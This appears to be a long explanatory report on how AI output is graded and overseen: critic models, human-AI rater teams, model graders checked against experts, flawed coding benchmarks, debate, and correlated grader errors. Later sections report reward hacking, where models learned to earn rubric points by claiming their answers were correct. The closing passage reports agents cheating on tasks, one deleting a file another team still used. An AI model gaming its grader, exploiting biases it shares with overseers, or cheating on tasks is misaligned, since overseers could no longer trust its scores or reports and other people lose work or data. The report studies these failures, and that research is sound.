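The best balance between missed bugs and false alarms depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic in training, where automated checks handle the false alarms, but not in a tool for programmers, who will stop using it if it wastes their time. They therefore accept that the deployed reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs.

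By December 2025 the reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Like Tutoria's edit rate, this figure is hard to interpret, because a programmer may act on a false alarm or ignore a real bug, and it does not include bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. They also report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but give no numbers.

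### Teams of human and AI raters

A critic helps a person review every answer. Developers can also divide the answers between people and an AI, as Texas does with student essays. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot was factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already supplied the correct labels.

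The AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

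The researchers then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output to help them with the low-confidence sentences. Three of the ten versions show the main result. The 45% in the table is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What workers saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
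| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | 45% | 70% |

Showing workers the AI's reasoning and verdict improved their performance where the AI was right but made it much worse where the AI was wrong. Showing them only the evidence also helped where the AI was right, without making them do worse where it was wrong. A critique is closer to the AI's reasoning than to evidence alone, since it argues that something is wrong with the answer. The experiment did not test critiques, so it does not prove that they have the same effect.

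The workers over-relied on the AI despite reading several times that its output could be misleading, and despite a bonus for accuracy that could double their hourly pay. People may also be slow to learn how far to trust an AI. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no difference to how workers treated the next seven.

The combined system's accuracy rose to 91.3% when workers were shown evidence. Some of that gain probably came from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because the final test was open to earlier participants. In a later round, experienced workers without AI help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence gave no significant benefit, and showing workers the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold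 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may have inflated the result slightly.

Dividing the work was much less useful in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online workers with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

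People could have added more, because the workers were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than guessing. Texas's confidence rule did find answers that the engine scored less reliably, but a rule like that only works if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

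Xu and colleagues also showed workers the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17 points where the model's first choice was right and 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers see this as over-reliance, though it is weaker than what Jain and colleagues found, because the model's wrong answers did not make these workers less accurate.

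In another version, the model broke each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This failed on every low-confidence deception question. For example, when asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model might produce subtasks about gardening.

### Comparison with teachers' review of AI drafts

| | Tutoria | FeedbackWriter | CriticGPT teams |
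|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees first | The student's answer, which they judge before the AI writes anything | The essay with the AI's verdicts | The code with the critic's comments |
| How to reject a comment | Edit or replace the draft | Leave it out | Delete it |
| Planted errors | None | None | In the code, but not in the test of teams |
| Comparison with AI alone | No | No | Yes |

CriticGPT's comments were on the screen from the start, so nobody knows which bugs the assisted contractors would have found by themselves. It would help to use the design from *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), in which participants recorded a decision on each image before seeing the AI's output and another afterwards. The researchers also compared the first decisions with those from a session without AI, which can show whether people try less hard when they know help is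 coming.

If a contractor did nothing, all of CriticGPT's comments stayed in place, whereas FeedbackWriter's final box stayed empty until a teaching assistant added something. Starting with a full list makes it easier for false criticisms to get through. With OpenAI's newer reviewer, the programmer who wrote the code decides whether to act on a comment, a little like a student deciding which of a teacher's corrections to accept. The programmer knows what the code is meant to do but may want to finish quickly.

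Like pre-scored essays, planted bugs can reveal errors that both the person and the critic missed. But they do not test whether people reject bad criticism. To test that, a developer would have to add convincing false criticisms to reviews of sound code and count how many the human reviewers accepted. McAleese and colleagues instead relied on raters to notice problems the critic had invented.

The CriticGPT and DeepMind studies measured the AI both alone and with people, which neither the Tutoria study nor the Michigan trial did, so they could show what people added. People reduced false claims in the CriticGPT study and improved verdicts on uncertain sentences in the DeepMind study. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and a stronger critic may leave people fewer false claims to remove. Jain and colleagues expect this kind of measurement to get harder as models improve,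 because it depends on experts who can supply the correct answers.

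## Model graders tested against human experts

People still make decisions when they use critic models and AI raters. In much of AI development, though, a model grader scores another model's answer and a program uses the score without any human decision.

A developer usually builds a model grader by prompting a general-purpose language model with the task, the answer to grade, and a rubric, reference answer or rival answer to judge it by. The grader returns verdicts, such as "met" or "not met" for each line of a rubric, and a program turns them into a score. Unlike traditional scoring engines, many model graders are not fitted to human scores, so nobody knows how well they agree with people until someone measures it.

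Which grading errors matter depends on how the score is used. A benchmark averages grades over many answers, so random errors largely cancel but a consistent bias remains. In training, each score is a reward, and the model can learn to produce the kinds of answers the grader scores too high. Benchmark scores also inform decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking coding ability as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

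### HealthBench: grading medical advice

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the AI summaries in Google's search results and gives two example criteria. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks each criterion separately. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

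A single wrong verdict can change a score substantially. Suppose a rubric gives 7 and 3 points for two useful statements and subtracts 8 for a dangerous one. An answer with both useful statements and no dangerous one should get 10 out of 10, but it gets 2 if the grader wrongly finds the dangerous statement in it.

To test the grader, OpenAI used 29,511 model responses that physicians had graded against 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. There were 60,896 physician grades, or about two per response. The statistic was macro-F1, which stops a grader from doing well by always giving the commoner verdict. It starts with

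$$F1_{\text{met}}=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

where $a$ counts the judgements on which grader and physician both said "met", and $b$ and $c$ count those on which only one of them did. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the responses, the grader reached 0.707 and physicians reached 0.681 with each other.

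These macro-F1 scores are on a different scale from the QWK figures for essays. With only two possible verdicts, QWK is the same as ordinary kappa, and if both graders mark the same share of criteria as met, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus 1. That gives roughly 0.41 for the grader and 0.36 for the physicians, far below the 0.70 that testing organisations look for. The grader passes the rule about loss relative to human agreement because the physicians agree so little with each other. The comparison is fairer than the one in the 2012 essay competition, because the grader and the physicians both had to match individual physicians.

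This test did not include most of the criteria the grader applies in practice. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) each belonged to a single conversation. The grader may do better on these, since many name a specific fact, or worse, since some need more medical knowledge.

A smaller test was less favourable to model graders. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan with the help of Japanese physicians. In a check on 52 cases, the model graders' agreement with physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. In kappa terms, the gap is about 0.11 or 0.12, just over the 0.10 that the essay-scoring rules allow, but 52 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

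In the Japanese study, similar averages also hid changes in individual verdicts. Across 18 models, the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation produced similar rankings, and the average score moved by only 0.027. But verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria that differed between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when the grader graded again. One criterion concerned a cough syrup whose Japanese counterpart has different ingredients. Swapping only the drug's name would have made the rubric penalise a true statement. A grader could apply such a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong grade, and agreement figures would not detect this failure of validity.

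### GDPval: grading professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work such as legal memos, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and its published "gold" set contains 220 of them, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

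OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A verdict scores 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between an expert's verdict $H$ and the grader's verdict $A$ is the average of

$$1-|H-A|$$

so a tie set against a clear preference earns half credit. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

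Patwardhan and colleagues describe the gap as only 5%, which would be within the 5.25 points that Texas allows for exact agreement. But on this measure, two raters choosing at random would agree at least 50% of the time, and a grader that called everything a tie would also score at least 50%. The grader covers 31% of the distance from 50% to perfect agreement, and the experts cover 42%. From that baseline, the loss is about 0.10, at the limit of the essay rule, and a higher baseline would make it larger.

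The breakdown by model is more worrying. The grader agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Such work may also be harder to judge because it is closer to the professionals' standard. But difficulty should lower agreement between experts too, and the grader came closest to matching the experts' agreement with each other on work by other companies' models. As with e-rater and test takers in China, overall agreement is tolerable but the grader does worse on one group, here the models made by its own developer.

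| Essay-scoring check | HealthBench grader, as retested | GDPval grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 0.707 macro-F1 | 65.7% |
| Agreement between experts | 0.681 macro-F1 | 70.8% |
| Loss relative to experts | None | 5.1 points |
| Mean difference | Not measured by macro-F1 | Not measured by the agreement formula |
| Subgroups | Not in the retest | By model: weaker on capable OpenAI models |

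The empty row for mean difference matters most. Neither statistic shows whether a grader is too generous or too harsh, so a reader can't tell whether GDPval's grader overrates OpenAI's models or misjudges them without favouring them. Hisada and colleagues do report the direction of their graders' errors and check whether graders favour their own answers.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts, whom they recommend as the main method of grading. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader was unreliable on them, such as those that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

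### When the tests were wrong

Running the code looks like a safer way to grade software. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from a real project and checks its fix with hidden tests written by the project's programmers. OpenAI built it in 2024 from a larger benchmark, having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw they found. They judged 59.4% of the problems to be seriously flawed:

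- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

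That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if all the unaudited problems were sound. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems, and its reasoning on one included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the problem didn't mention. The faulty tests therefore rewarded models for having seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

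The 2024 reviewers had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject. The 2026 auditors started from a list of problems that a strong model kept failing, which is a much better clue to faulty tests. But auditing failures can't reveal bad solutions that passed, just as appeals in Texas rarely reveal scores that are too high.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written fixes. Most of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Even after METR adjusted for their strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Many rejections concerned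 style or project conventions, but some fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code.

METR also found valid fixes among the failed ones for only one of 27 problems. This conflicts with OpenAI's audit less than it seems to. METR asked whether a maintainer would accept a particular failed fix, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct one, and only for problems that o3 struggled with. Because METR's sample had only 27 problems, the true rate could also be as high as 19%.

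### Grading what a maintainer would accept

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging. Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Ordinary tests check behaviour, while a language model grades qualities such as readability. Another language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a function's name.

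The quality checks are similar to writing essays to fool e-rater, as people have done. Each task's author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then writes a valid solution unlike the official one and sees whether it fails. The author must also write four solutions of different quality to show that the rubric can separate them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers than the previous version. New criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model fixes a reported bug everywhere it occurs in the code. Cognition's reviewers also audited the prompts, rubrics and official solutions more strictly, and the official solution now differs from the project's real one in 80% of tasks, up from 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

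No maintainer reads the submitted solutions during grading, so the score is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, which suggests that a rubric written by one maintainer includes some personal preferences. One FrontierCode blocker fails a solution that prints exactly the right warnings, because the way it prints them might cause trouble if someone changed the code later. Another maintainer might accept that solution. The best test would be to have maintainers who had not seen the rubric review a random sample of graded solutions, including some that scored zero. Epoch AI labels *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version, "Not enough info".

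### How much people check in 2026

Most research papers that use a model grader now include a human check, typically of 50 to a few hundred answers. The five in the table below cover a wide range of subjects. *BLUEX v2* (2026) graded answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looked for undesirable behaviour in models' responses. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested models under pressure to make a profit, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) checked whether plans for automated tasks were valid.

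| Study | Human sample | Kappa: grader and human | Kappa: two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 200 judgements | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | 100 responses | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.68 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 responses, 100 read twice | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *Generating Workflow DAGs* | 100 plans, 22 read twice | 0.82 | 0.82 |

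Where the grader has two figures, each compares it with a different person. The figures for epistemic authority cover the hardest of its four labels. The Brazilian grader fails the essay rule because its agreement with people is 0.13 to 0.18 lower than people's agreement with each other. It also tended to accept answers that people rejected. *BLUEX v2* calls leniency the preferable bias for a benchmark that ranks models, but in training a lenient grader would reward wrong answers.

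Blind reading is common but not universal. In the workflow study, the annotators did not see the grader's verdict, its reasons, or the name of the model that wrote the plan. However, the annotators were two of the paper's authors, and only 22 of the plans had two readers. The readers agreed on 20 of those, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 71% to 99%.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians, blind to each other and to the grader, checked 159 answers. To be accepted, the grader needed either a macro-F1 that reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own or a 95% confidence interval that included their average. The second criterion makes it easier for a mediocre grader to pass on a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

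Model graders are also still tested against human targets that are easy to meet. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had people rate 198 outputs, a random 5% of one model's total, and compared the grader's ratings with the average of three human ratings. The grader agreed with that average better than the raters agreed with each other, which the paper sensibly attributes to averaging.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), four human raters and two AI models judged the graders' final labels. This is a useful change because each grader combines several small decisions into a label, and the combination could be wrong even if each decision was usually right. The AI raters are a weaker check if models share the same errors.

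In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had two people read each of 2,598 responses to multi-step reasoning questions. The annotators first judged the reasoning without seeing the model's final answer, then whether the reasoning supported that answer, and saw the correct answer only at the end. A third person settled disagreements, which occurred on 31.7% of responses. The researchers found 145 responses in which the evidence supported every step, but the reasoning pursued the wrong question or did not lead to the answer given. In one, a model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first but answered *Please Give*.

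Chu and colleagues ran three standard automated checkers on the same responses. When set to flag no more than 5% of the good responses, the best checker caught 11% of these failures. It missed the rest because it compared claims with the evidence, and every claim was true. Some of the Michigan assistants had noticed a similar weakness in rubrics. Two graders designed to look for the missing links each caught a little over 42% of the failures.

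### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A human sample can do more than decide whether a grader is good enough. It can also measure the grader's bias, so that researchers can subtract it from the average. One way to do this is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

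Here $\hat p$ is the grader's average over all answers. The second term is the average amount by which the grader's verdicts $\hat Y_j$ exceed the human verdicts $Y_j$ in a random sample of $m$ answers.

Agnoli and colleagues' study supplies real numbers to try this on. They used a model called HallOumi to check whether the web pages cited in Google's AI summaries supported what the summaries claimed. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of 12,175 statements. People then checked 100 statements:

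| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| **Human: not supported** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

HallOumi was 13 points too strict in the sample (54% instead of 67%), so the PPI estimate is 47.1 + 13 = 60.1%. If the sample was random, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 68%. Agnoli and colleagues used a different correction, based on how often HallOumi misses each kind of statement, and got 56.7%, with an interval from 45% to 69%. The uncorrected interval, 46% to 48%, was so narrow because it reflected the number of statements and ignored HallOumi's bias.

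The 100 human verdicts alone would have given 67%, plus or minus 9 points. Adding the 12,175 machine verdicts through PPI narrows the margin only to 8 points. A grader that tracked human judgement more closely would narrow it further. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that using a grader this way is worthwhile when the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4. HallOumi's is almost exactly 0.40. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

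Arawjo also warns that a grader's high agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In his simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent grader makes fewer random errors that could hide a small bias, so the bias shows up as a clear but false difference.

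Developers comparing models need to measure the grader's bias separately for each model. If a grader favours its own company's model, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the favouritism in place. PPI also assumes the human verdicts are correct, and only one person checked each of the 100 statements in the example.

The method also doesn't correct individual grades. Agnoli and colleagues can use it to learn that HallOumi wrongly rejected many statements, but not to identify which of the unchecked statements it wrongly rejected. That is enough for a benchmark average. It doesn't help much in training, where the model learns from each grade separately, or in a release decision that depends on a rare and serious failure, which a small random sample will usually miss.

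## Where the comparison with AI output fails

A sample of human grades can correct a model grader's average only if the people grading can tell good answers from bad ones. Essay scoring relies on this assumption and three others: that writers and graders make mistakes for different reasons, that writers adapt slowly to a grader, and that somebody will complain about a bad score. All these assumptions are weaker when an AI does the writing.

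### When the reviewer can't judge the work

People who score ninth-grade essays write better than nearly all ninth-graders, but a person reviewing a long proof or a change to a large codebase may know less than the model that wrote it. The best-tested proposal for this situation is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an equally capable opponent. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, where a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

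In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains that year when they tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, mostly without hiding anything from them. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A code reviewer has a different problem because they can already see all the evidence.

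Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied that harder case with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a critic argued that the solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model gave a verdict. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two it made no difference. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked much less for themselves after a critique, which looks a lot like automation bias. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique, much like CriticGPT's, gave most of the benefit, and further rounds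 of argument added no measurable benefit.

Debate has also improved human judges' accuracy, but their accuracy was low to begin with. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

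| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Judges guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time. The percentages for individual people imply about 92 judges, so their true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Debate made them more accurate than they had been, but not clearly more accurate than guessing. The consultancy result is partly due to the study's design, because the consultant had to defend the false statement half the time. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

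Rhetoric can also sway a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue about who was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a fact placed to anchor the judge, choosing the right and wrong sides equally often. Across 369 people, each judging one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary bad rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so the experiment is a reasonable model of the danger.

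Defenders of debate can reply that a reviewer only needs to settle the step the two sides dispute, not follow the whole proof. The judges in these experiments were also amateurs or weak models, and a professional with time and tools should do better. This defense is plausible for a codebase, where a critic can supply an input that makes the program fail and the reviewer can run it. It is weaker when the disputed step takes years of training to understand.

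### Graders that share the author's mistakes

A blind second reading works because two readers seldom make the same mistake. Human raters share some biases, but if the student who wrote the essay has them too, it is for different reasons. A model grader may have been trained on much of the same data as the model it grades, or may be the same model, so the two may share biases for the same reasons.

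Suppose a model grader gives 1,000 right-or-wrong verdicts and gets 80 of them wrong. A second grader checks the same answers, and a person reads every answer on which the two disagree. If both graders have the error rate $p$ and their errors have the correlation $\rho$, the share of answers that both get wrong is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the two graders' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both are wrong on the same 0.64% of answers, or about 6 in 1,000. The second grader then exposes the other 74 of the first grader's 80 errors. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on the same 48 or so answers, so the second grader exposes only about 32 errors and the rest appear confirmed.

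The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in cases with a known correct choice. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Using a grader from another company did not help much, because errors by leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as errors by three Gemini models.

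Small models that anyone can download were right only about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. Putting these rough figures into the example gives a surprising result:

| Second grader | Errors exposed, out of 80 | Correct verdicts a person must also read, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 74 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
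| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The worse grader exposes more errors because it makes different ones. The price is nearly ten times as many false alarms.

Adding more graders runs into the same limit. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent graders $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten small-model graders whose errors had an average correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.21$ were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

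*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that shared mistakes also inflate grades. Nine models judged answers to exam questions without seeing the correct ones, and each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The study can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, and its models are old. More worryingly, it found that the mistakes of 130 models grew more alike as the models became more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern.

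The problem also occurs with student essays. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave essays by learners of English to four AI graders. The graders' average QWK was 0.38 with one another but only 0.18 with the human scores. Human raters reached 0.50. People put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of the AI graders put more than about 4% there. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, was no more accurate on the essays when it was confident than when it wasn't, so using its confidence to decide which essays go to human reviewers, as Texas does with its engine, would not have found its errors. Across seven datasets, the other three graders repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

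Some of these "errors" may be fair disagreements. Jev made 72 confident errors on answers with several human raters, and 62 of them were on answers where the raters had disagreed with each other. The AI graders may also have lacked scoring conventions that the raters knew. A fifth grader, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human label on 51.0% of the essay scores, close to the human raters' own rate of 51.4%. A bias shared by many AI graders is therefore not inevitable, though Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why the Decider didn't have it.

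#### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own writing may favor it, a bias called *self-preference*. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges could see the names.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated how much models favour their own output. A model that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to identify the correct one. To separate these explanations, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning on average,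 and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance after this correction, though some models, such as Gemma 2, still clearly favoured themselves.

This is a good reply to the charge of favouritism, but the concern about oversight largely remains, because a model that can't recognise a wrong answer to a question it got wrong is a poor second reader of its own work, whatever the reason.

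### Training against the grader

Students learn to please a scoring engine slowly. Each one writes a few essays, sees few scores and relies on teachers or coaching schools to work out what the engine rewards. A model in training may write millions of answers, receive a score for each and change after every batch to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the grader's score into three parts:

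$$\text{score}=\text{true quality}+\text{bias}+\text{noise}$$

Random grading errors largely average out in training, but training reinforces the grader's bias. Once true quality becomes hard to improve, it is easier to raise the score by exploiting that bias. Suppose a misleading phrase that earns undeserved credit appears in one answer in 10,000. It will probably be missing from a validation sample, as a rare gamed essay would be. But at that rate, it will appear about 100 times in a training run that grades a million answers. Because it is rewarded each time, it will become more common.

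Gao and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then trained a language model to score well with one of the imitations. The language model's score from the imitation kept rising. Its gold score rose at first and then fell as training moved the model further from where it had started, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

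The same thing happens when a language model does the grading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to earn rubric points by claiming that their answers were correct. When a language model regraded the answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

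Developers can slow this down with two methods that make the grader harder to exploit, but neither removes its bias. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge gave a verdict, and trained the critic along with the solver. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. Without a length limit, though, critics won almost every case because the judge favoured longer arguments, so the researchers limited them to at most 150 words. The simpler method, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. A separate, stricter judge then scored the trained models up to 7% higher on new questions.

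Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

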